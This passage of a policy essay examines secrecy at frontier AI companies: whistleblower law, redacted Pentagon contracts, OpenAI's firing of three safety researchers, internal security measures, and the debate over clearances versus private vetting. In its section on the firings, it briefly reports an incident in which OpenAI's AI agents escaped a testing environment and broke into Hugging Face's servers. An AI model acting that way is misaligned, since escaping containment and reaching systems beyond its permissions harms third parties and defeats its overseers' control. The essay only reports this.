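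Even if the danger did qualify, a state law cannot authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets. The researcher could give California's attorney general only unclassified facts, for instance that OpenAI had ignored a step in its published safety framework. A report to a cleared federal inspector general could include the classified facts too.

For uncleared staff, SB 53 fills a gap in the defence contractors' law, which doesn't cover safety problems unrelated to a defence contract. Most frontier research is unrelated to one. But SB 53's list of approved recipients for reports leaves out journalists and independent evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law doesn't protect an employee who takes a safety concern to them.

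### What companies may remove from their safety documents

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States", or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

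The company decides what national security requires, and it doesn't need a classification decision to justify the redaction. A passage removed on this ground is unlikely to be classified, because staff write these documents on ordinary computers, where classified information is not allowed. The exception is more useful for unclassified details that could help an attacker, such as which questions got a model to explain part of a weapon. So "national security" beside a blank passage doesn't necessarily mean that the government asked for the redaction.

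New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally had a tougher rule on redactions. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 let companies redact their public safety documents, though its list of reasons did not mention national security by name. State officials could ask for a fuller copy, with only the redactions that federal law required. New York then rewrote the act largely on California's model, with similar grounds for redaction, including national security. Under California's approach, the company keeps the full text, so officials who doubt a redaction would probably have to open an investigation to read it.

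SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company may not replace the missing passage with something false. But a document can still omit the result that would worry people most, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

### What the Pentagon contracts leave out

Under the NISPOM rule for contractors, companies also need the government's approval before publicly releasing information about a classified contract, even if that information is unclassified. Basic facts, such as the contract's existence and general subject, are exempt. OpenAI could therefore publish a few clauses of its February agreement without being free to publish the rest.

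However, OpenAI has not shown that the Pentagon is the only obstacle. When The Intercept disputed the "minimal refusal rates" wording with the company, it did not provide the final contract, which could have settled the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract. He promised a full account of the mistake and said he would look into sharing the correct version, then stopped answering.

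The papers are public only because The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The first releases ran to more than 400 pages but did not include Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not comment to The Intercept on their contracts. OpenAI told The Intercept that the agreement it signed includes its three red lines.

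The government gave two kinds of reason for removing the descriptions of additional products and services from the later contracts.

The Pentagon can cite military secrecy to withhold a description of what it is buying, because the description might reveal an operation, a weakness or a plan. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information from disclosure, and other laws let the Pentagon withhold certain sensitive information that is not classified, so a redaction does not prove that the text is classified. Only the government can waive military secrecy as a ground for withholding.

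**Corporate confidentiality.** The same description might reveal an unreleased product or how a company sets its prices. A separate exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the government has not had to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. It is usually enough that the company keeps the information private. Agencies normally ask the company if it objects before they release such information, and the company can choose not to object.

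The Intercept reports both grounds for the redactions but doesn't match them to particular passages, so readers can't tell how much of the text OpenAI could release by waiving its own confidentiality claim alone. This matters most for the blacked-out section on oversight. The Pentagon has a good reason to hide that section if it names the classified systems that OpenAI's staff can inspect, but if it only describes how often staff meet officials and what they may ask, both sides could probably publish it without helping an enemy.

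Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology argued that the public deserves to know how the department uses the technology and "under what constraints". The constraints need less secrecy than the uses, since OpenAI has already described some of the constraints to defend the deal.

### Secrets that belong to a company

Commercial secrecy can keep information from a legislature even if no government has classified it. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but the published report had passages missing. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

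A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), writing that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair responded the same day in a reply with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the committee would read it in private, so a good reason not to publish it did not justify withholding it from them.

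Byrne has a point. Congress has secure rooms and cleared staff so that a few elected members can examine even Top Secret programmes. Legislatures have no similar routine for company secrets, although whether AI has begun to speed up its own development could matter as much as many classified questions. Anthropic also has reason to worry about other developers, because a leak that helped them move faster would worsen the problem the committee is studying. But a confidential copy would reduce that risk, and White's letter did not explain why even that would be too dangerous.

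### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The clearest case of staff losing their jobs over information also seems to be commercial. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. The company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which relays the Journal's report.

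They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. In a public statement on 9 October, it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the dismissals "were not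 about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has not published the policies or identified the information.

The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the safety committee on which Paul Nakasone sits. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Their circumstances differ:

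- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter argues that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its rules as it went along.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter describes checks with his managers, discussions with board members and senior executives, and the removal of sensitive details before he shared anything.
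- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking material for an article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a shared board memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

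Outsiders can't decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without repeating the disclosure or invading someone's privacy. But the phrase "clear policies" is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of rules that changed during the investigation. The company could also publish its policy on outside evaluators without discussing any individual.

There is no public sign that the case involved classified information. OpenAI referred to its own policies, and Korbak and colleagues never mention clearances or government secrets. The subjects they describe, such as an internal investigation and an executive's inbox, sound like ordinary company matters. Classified material is unlikely but can't be ruled out, because OpenAI has not specified what the three mishandled. A company that suspects a leak of classified information has to report it to the government,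 but neither the company nor the government would necessarily announce it.

California's whistleblower law may not help the three much. They might count as employees who manage safety risks, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR. They also say they were sharing information as part of their work, not whistleblowing, and a company can largely set its own rules for that kind of sharing.

According to Forlini, Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". That fear could silence people who have never seen a classified document. A cleared employee can at least ask a security officer whether something is classified. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to give its staff similarly clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators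 ongoing access similar to an employee's.

By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

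## How does research change inside the companies?

Researchers at the leading AI companies now see less of their colleagues' work. OpenAI has closed off projects and rooms to most of its staff, Meta has closed off a building, and Anthropic monitors its employees for signs of theft. These measures mostly protect commercial secrets, and the companies would probably have adopted them without any classified contracts. Classified work affects fewer people, but its effects are harder for a company to undo. Cleared staff can't share some of what they know, and the team that could fix a fault in a classified deployment may never hear about it.

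### Tents at OpenAI

"Tenting" is OpenAI's term for restricting a project's code, data and conversations to employees admitted to that project. The company was already doing this in 2024, while it developed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Only employees admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which summarises a July 2025 Financial Times report. Admission meant permission from OpenAI, not a government security clearance.

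By mid-2025 OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and moved its most sensitive technology to computers with no internet connection. Its other internal systems could reach the internet only with explicit approval. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), citing a second Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has since added turnstiles to its offices and that private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules.

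These measures look a lot like the government's system for secrets, but their timing makes the Pentagon a less likely cause. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, considers three possible explanations: the Pentagon, Chinese espionage, and Meta's campaign to hire away OpenAI's developers. OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI's own Pentagon contract came that summer. Microsoft had put GPT-4 on a classified network in 2024, but that did not make OpenAI's research methods classified.

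Espionage and rivalry are harder to separate, because a Chinese AI company is both a foreign threat and a competitor. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Tenting doesn't prevent that, because anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. It protects unpublished methods, which an employee could take to Meta as easily as to a company in China. OpenAI has denied that it was responding to competition, according to Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025). The offline computers make most sense as a defence against hackers, but a rule against discussing o1 near other OpenAI employees seems at least partly aimed at rivals.

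OpenAI's internal security restrictions slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). One person complained that "you either had everything or nothing". The company later began giving people access to the parts they needed. These accounts come from unnamed insiders, and nobody has published figures on how much time OpenAI lost.

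The companies had already started telling outsiders less, without a classification order requiring it. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position.

### Meta's closed building

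Meta's restrictions date from the summer of 2025, when it was hiring researchers from its rivals on very large pay packages. Huang reports in *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs* that staff needed special badges to pass through two layers of security to reach the new lab. Constantin reports that by November 2026 the lab had a building in Menlo Park that other staff could not enter, and that even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit.

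Classified work is a poor explanation for Meta's restricted research area. Meta was not among the eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. In September 2025 it also let a journalist tour the area, which no security officer would allow in a working SCIF. *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, published in Sources, describes walking past a couple of dozen researchers and whiteboards that may have held plans for Meta's next model, though the journalist could not decipher them.

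Meta may have restricted access partly to move faster. When it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, it spared the small group inside the restricted area. Alexandr Wang, who runs the division, told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Restricting access keeps out spies, but it also keeps out colleagues who might weigh in on decisions. Meta had also just paid a great deal for what its new researchers knew, and other companies could try to hire them.

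### Anthropic's watch on its own staff

Anthropic's best-known security measures apply to people who can access its model weights. In 2023, before it began working for the military, the company argued for "two-party control" over all systems used to build and run frontier models. Its *Frontier model security* describes an arrangement in which nobody has permanent access to the most important systems, and employees who need access must ask a coworker for temporary access.

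In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections for its most capable models. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights and a list of the only programs staff computers may run. The controls were mainly meant to stop skilled non-state attackers. A critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, quotes the company's safety policy of the time, which covered "basic insider risk" but put employees working for a foreign state out of scope. That exclusion suggests that classified contracts were not the main reason for the controls, since classified work would call for protection against foreign agents on the staff.

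Anthropic has since paid more attention to insider risks. In its share prospectus, it warns that governments and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join, and it told the Financial Times that it runs insider-risk monitoring. According to Anthropic's advertisement for an insider risk investigator, the job includes interviewing employees and examining logs from software that records security events, tracks data leaving the company and flags unusual behaviour.

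Classified work probably does play some part here. The rules for cleared contractors require an insider-threat programme, so Anthropic could not keep its facility clearances without one. But that requirement concerns classified information and the people with access to it, and a company with no government customers would still want to know if someone was copying its weights.

### The recording device at OpenAI

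On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near it about six times that month. He was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI installed a camera there, which filmed him on 5 October entering and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him four days later, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

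Prosecutors charged Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. In October the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, refused bail because he found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay a bond of any amount, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque.

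Tse changed his mind on 24 November and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports the defence's argument that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating.

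The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail, and the court set a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Prosecutors say they have dozens of recordings of meetings he did not attend, with AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. At least one meeting involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may have included trade secrets, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His lawyer says he has complied with the terms of his release and will not flee.

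If the allegations are true, tenting had an obvious gap, because it divides information among teams but executives discuss all the teams' work in one room. The researchers consulted for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want tighter control over what employees can access. OpenAI could also adopt some SCIF rules, such as keeping personal electronics out and searching rooms for devices, without requiring anyone to get a security clearance.

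Companies had reason to worry about insiders before this case. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A jury convicted him in January 2026. But fear of spies can turn into suspicion of a whole group, a concern that City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* raises about Silicon Valley's many engineers of Asian descent.

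### What classified work adds

A company can relax its own secrecy rules when they get in the way, as OpenAI did with its tents, but not the government's. A researcher who needs to see a colleague's tented project can ask a manager and might have access the same afternoon. If the project is classified, the researcher may wait most of a year for a clearance, and a colleague on a visa may never get access.

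Cleared researchers sometimes know why a change matters but can't explain it. IBM engineers were in this position in the 1970s, when they were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard. They discovered a powerful attack on ciphers of that kind, designed theirs to resist it, and kept the attack secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders saw unexplained design choices and suspected a back door. Academics published the same attack around 1990, and an IBM designer confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about it for twenty years.

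An AI company could face a smaller version of this every week. Suppose a cleared engineer learns on a Secret network that a model mistranslates military slang in one Arabic dialect. The engineer may be allowed to tell the training team only that a customer wants better Arabic. The team might then spend a month on the wrong dialect, or decide that the request is less urgent than a complaint it can read in full.

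On a public service, a company's researchers could read the failed answers. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said the military's Maven users preferred ChatGPT to Claude. Anthropic's researchers would presumably like to know why, but the conversations that could explain it are on networks they can't search. Cleared staff can sometimes write an unclassified version of a lesson, as the government's nuclear experts did for Anthropic's classifier, but that takes time. The total effect of these delays is unknown, and the best examples are probably classified.

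### Staff who leave or object

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned on 7 March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that domestic surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Reuters, *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon*, 2026). She also said that AI has an important role in national security, but complained that "the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined" (AFP, *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal*, 2026). OpenAI had added surveillance clauses to the contract five days before she resigned.

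Many headlines called Kalinowski the head of robotics. OpenAI said in a statement that she ran hardware and operations within the robotics division and was not a researcher (The Decoder, *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026). Oreskovic (2026) describes her as leading the hardware and robotics operations teams, which is closer to OpenAI's version. Nothing suggests that robotics had a part in the classified deployment, so a company can evidently lose people over a classified contract they would never have worked on.

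Employees have also protested in groups. In 2018 more than 3,100 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, then a programme for analysing drone footage, according to the New York Times. Google let the contract lapse. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, asked the company to end its military contracts, according to an August report in Time.

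Two more letters followed in 2026. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to hold to the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. TechCrunch counted more than 300 signatures from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI on 27 February, the day OpenAI signed its agreement. In late April, about 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that staff might not know about harmful uses on a classified network or be able to stop them. Within days, Google was on the Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified work.

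Six hundred people is well under 1 percent of Google's workforce, though probably a larger share of its AI researchers. Signatures don't show how many people later left, turned down a transfer or worked with less enthusiasm. But the April letter was about classification itself, so its signers might have accepted some of the same work if they had been able to see it.

### What studies of secrecy have found

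No published study compares AI researchers who do classified work with those who don't, so the best figures come from other fields. The economist Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War. The orders covered about 11,000 patent applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An inventor who received one could not publish the invention or file for a patent abroad, and the office stopped processing the application. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

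In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Gross compared inventions and companies that the secrecy orders affected more with those they affected less. The orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view. But fewer later inventions built on the secret ones, which were also harder to turn into products. Companies also moved their patenting away from the fields where they had received orders until at least 1960, some fifteen years after the secrecy ended. That last finding is the most worrying for an AI company, because people may stop pursuing a line of research if it keeps leading to work they can't publish or discuss.

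The comparison has several weaknesses. The Patent Office chose inventions for secrecy because they mattered to the war, so they may have differed from ordinary ones in ways that Gross could not fully measure. American patents did not list citations to earlier patents until 1947, which makes it hard to trace what engineers built on during the war. Secrecy orders also covered the invention itself, whereas today's classified AI contracts mostly cover what the government does with a model, and the company can still use the methods behind it.

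Company secrecy can also reduce later research. Heidi Williams, another economist, studied genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera restricted the use of its data until the public project sequenced the same genes, which took up to two years. Williams (2013) found that these genes led to 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development than genes that had always been public. Celera's case is closer to tenting, because a company set the terms and could change them. But tenting restricts a company's own researchers rather than outsiders, and they can still ask to be let in. Neither study can be used to estimate how much research is lost inside an AI company.

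### The case that little changes

People who have done classified research might object that it has its own critics and standards. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, review each other's work. In 2015, a National Academies committee judged this peer review generally healthy but wanted more competition between designs. The intelligence agencies have had a classified journal for cybersecurity research. Secret research can also be excellent. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics did.

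But GCHQ made little use of the idea, and everyone else had to rediscover it. AI companies would also find the laboratories' system hard to copy. Livermore can show Los Alamos a weapon design because both work for the same government. A cleared OpenAI researcher who wanted an expert opinion might find that the best-qualified cleared experts work for Google and Anthropic. Even if the government approved the meeting, OpenAI's lawyers could forbid it.

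Very few people at these companies are likely to do classified work, since a company may not clear more staff than its contracts need. For now, most researchers probably never meet a cleared colleague or notice that one has stopped discussing some of their work. That would change if the Pentagon went ahead with its plan to train models on classified data, since probably only cleared staff could study the results.

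### What data would settle it

The companies could answer much of this from their own records. They know when they restricted each project, which would show whether the restrictions followed government contracts or product launches. They also know how many of their researchers hold clearances and how much time those researchers spend on classified work.

Because clearances are slow, a company could measure how they affect employees' work by comparing people it nominated in the same quarter, some cleared early and others still waiting. It would look at the code they contributed, the internal reports they wrote, how often they worked with other teams, and whether they stayed. Comparing cleared staff with everyone else would be misleading because the company chooses whom to nominate. People with relatives abroad tend to wait longer, which could bias the results, but the company could allow for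 this by comparing people with similar backgrounds.

Two useful measures of how lessons from deployment reach the training team are the number of faults cleared staff find on classified networks and the time it takes the team to get a description it can use. The Pentagon would have to agree to the count, but it could release the totals without describing any of the faults.

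## Should more frontier research require a clearance?

Requiring clearances for more frontier researchers would make it somewhat harder for a foreign intelligence service to recruit or plant an employee. It would do much less to stop hackers and careless talk, and it would extend the delays and secrecy of classified work, which now affect few people, to the teams that build the models. So even people who want far better security disagree about whether the government or the companies should decide whom to trust.

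Under current law, the government can't simply require clearances for more frontier research. Companies can get clearances only for staff who need them for classified contracts, and the government can't classify privately funded research, so a cleared researcher working on a company's own model would have no classified secrets to keep. To change that, the government would have to commission or take over the research, or Congress would have to pass an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI.

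### The case for cleared teams

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for requiring clearances in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might be three or four years away. He argued that the methods for building it would be America's most important defence secrets, that China would eventually do whatever it took to steal them, and that no private company could stop it. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the model weights even if a private company did everything it could to protect them. In the expert's view, only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10 percent.

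Under Aschenbrenner's plan, all researchers would work in SCIFs and hold clearances. They would accept constant monitoring, integrity tests and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", and each would know only part of the work. He would put the government in charge of security because it can investigate people more deeply than a company can, threaten leakers with prison, and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states steal secrets.

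He tells people who worry about slowing research that a company accepting a 10 percent slowdown alone will lose ground to its rivals, but if every company accepts it, the country keeps 90 percent of its speed and all of its lead. His calculation rests on the assumptions that secrecy slows research by about 10 percent and that everything leaks without it. The 10 percent figure is illustrative, not measured, and total leakage is an extreme case. If strict secrecy slowed research by 40 percent and prevented only some of the leaks, the tradeoff would look much worse.

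Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at each company need the full details of a given breakthrough, so his argument supports clearing far fewer people than his list suggests. He also admits that quantitative trading firms, such as Jane Street, protect secrets without clearances, even though an employee could pass those secrets on in an hour's conversation. These firms don't always succeed. Two months before the essay appeared, Jane Street sued two former traders for allegedly taking a strategy to a competitor. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to copy firms like these immediately, then move rapidly to much stricter measures, in cooperation with the government, over the next couple of years as Chinese espionage grew.

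His historical example also fits his case poorly. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi, who was under no secrecy order, not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists relied on a mistaken measurement, rejected graphite and lost time, though historians disagree about how much this mattered. Neither Szilard nor Fermi was yet an American citizen, and an Army intelligence report that year advised against employing either on secret work.

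A later chapter, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) summarises, forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special-forces operators and AI executives, warns that such a project would not be easy to set up or secure. The US government has not been moving steadily towards one. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

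Some of those making this case have money at stake. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests based on his forecasts and was worth $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to a *Fortune* profile (Goldman, 2025). ClearanceJobs, which calls personnel vetting "a central line of defense" for AI, is a recruitment site for people with clearances.

### Tighter security without classification

The main alternative comes from a report by RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed 32 security and AI specialists about how to stop the theft of model weights. It defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Security Level 1 (SL1) should keep out amateurs, while SL5 should withstand the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most, each with perhaps 1,000 people and $1 billion. RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 in 2024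 and that any company trying would probably need help from the national security agencies.

Aschenbrenner calls RAND's report the best public resource on the subject, and its SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and SCI material. Aschenbrenner and RAND therefore want many of the same walls, guards and isolated networks. But RAND relies more on limiting what anyone can do, trustworthy or not. From SL3 upward, for example, researchers work with the weights only through software that lets them send inputs, receive outputs and adjust the model, but not read the weights file. At SL4, hardware also limits how fast data can leave, so a spy on the research team could use the model but would struggle to steal it.

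The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has drafted a standard for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. The aim is for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies.

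Its rules for staff are a private version of the government's clearance system. The company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close it brings someone to the weights and other critical systems. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire, and for the top two levels investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. Staff at level three must report foreign contacts, and those at level four must also give notice of their travel. Only people at level five may enter the protected area unescorted, and two of them must always be present. The company's security chief or a site manager, rather than a government official, approves the rooms.

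Because the company does the vetting, the legal bar on clearing non-citizens does not apply, although export rules still do. The company can also loosen a rule that isn't working, publish a result or invite an outside evaluator without asking an agency.

Private vetting can't draw on the government's files. A private investigator can check court records and call former employers, but perhaps only an intelligence agency would know that a foreign service has already approached the applicant. Thiergart and colleagues accept this and leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough at this level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national programme that would cover personnel security as well as hardware, software and facilities. The vetting help that the White House offered companies in June 2026 could also fill some of the gap.

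Company secrecy isn't necessarily easier on researchers than government secrecy, either. People denied a government clearance can appeal, but a company decides what appeal, if any, to offer someone who fails its check. The work could also be as slow as classified work. Under the draft standard, researchers who study a model's internal workings, an important part of safety research, would need to run their code inside the enclosure that holds the weights. They couldn't write code interactively there, and every program would have to be tested and digitally signed before it ran. Someone who now tries twenty small experiments in an afternoon might manage one or two.

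### The case against wider secrecy

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, contains the most careful version of the worry about power. Forethought considers what would happen if all Western AGI development moved into one project close to the US government. It thinks the effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would give so few people so much power.

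Part of the danger is that fewer people could catch wrongdoing. If a few leaders secretly trained a model to be loyal to them instead of to the public, noticing it would take experts who understood such models, had access to this one and did not depend on those leaders. There are more such people when several companies compete, and the companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's products. A single project could have formal checks and balances instead, but Forethought points out that a government can drop a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

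This argument only partly applies, because clearing researchers at several rival companies would not merge the companies. But a clearance requirement would still shrink the group of people who could notice something wrong, and let one government decide who belongs to it. It would also rule out more recruits than export controls do, because permanent residents can't hold clearances.

Outside safety researchers would also lose access. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, wrote *Gatekeeping the Frontier* in June 2026, just after the export order on Anthropic's models. The paper argues that evaluators will need more access as models grow more sophisticated, while officials are making decisions about access in private, using criteria nobody else can see. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Act gives officials published legal powers to examine models and bring in independent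 experts.

Supporters of clearances can reply that outsiders already see little of frontier research. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and Congress has better access to classified programmes than to company secrets. If frontier research became classified, a few elected representatives might learn more about it than they do now. That would help only if they had the time and technical knowledge to ask the right questions. Everyone else, including allied governments and most academics, would know less.

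Some critics fear that visible militarisation would lead rivals to respond in kind. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world it warns about, and Forethought expects that China would react to a single American project by speeding up and trying harder to steal from it. The evidence for such reactions is thin, and none shows that clearances in particular have provoked them. RUSI points to new European and British plans for "sovereign" AI, but it thinks these are encouraged by the risk that foreign customers will lose access to American models, not by the vetting of American staff. Secrecy can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb, although Soviet spies had already reported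 on the British programme.

### Would clearances stop theft?

Clearances protect against some kinds of attack better than others. RAND warns that strong defences against one kind do not make up for gaps elsewhere, because a thief needs only one way in.

| Route | What a clearance adds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited employee | Checks of government records, reports of foreign contacts, continuous vetting | People who hide their motives or change after vetting |
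| Planted applicant | A deeper look at the past, and the exclusion of nearly all non-citizens | Citizens with clean records |
| Remote intrusion | Almost nothing | Software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers |
| Leaked idea | A lifelong duty of silence, if the idea is classified | Memory, careless talk, everything unclassified |

Some insiders with clearances have spied for foreign governments. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for sixteen years until her arrest in 2001. Cuba had recruited her before she joined the agency, and she passed a polygraph while spying. Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow, on and off, for more than twenty years. Wenheng Zhao, a US Navy sailor, gave military information to a Chinese intelligence officer for less than $15,000.

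The closest parallel for an AI company is probably the CIA's loss of its hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer with a clearance, copied them from an isolated network in 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks. The CIA's own review found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable storage. The agency admitted that it might never have known about the theft if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet. It had vetted its staff but lacked the ordinary precautions that RAND would expect of a careful company.

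These cases show that vetting sometimes fails, but they don't show that it is useless. Millions of Americans hold clearances and very few are caught spying, though nobody can count the spies who were never caught or the people the questionnaire deterred. There is also no good figure for how often uncleared employees steal, which would be needed for comparison.

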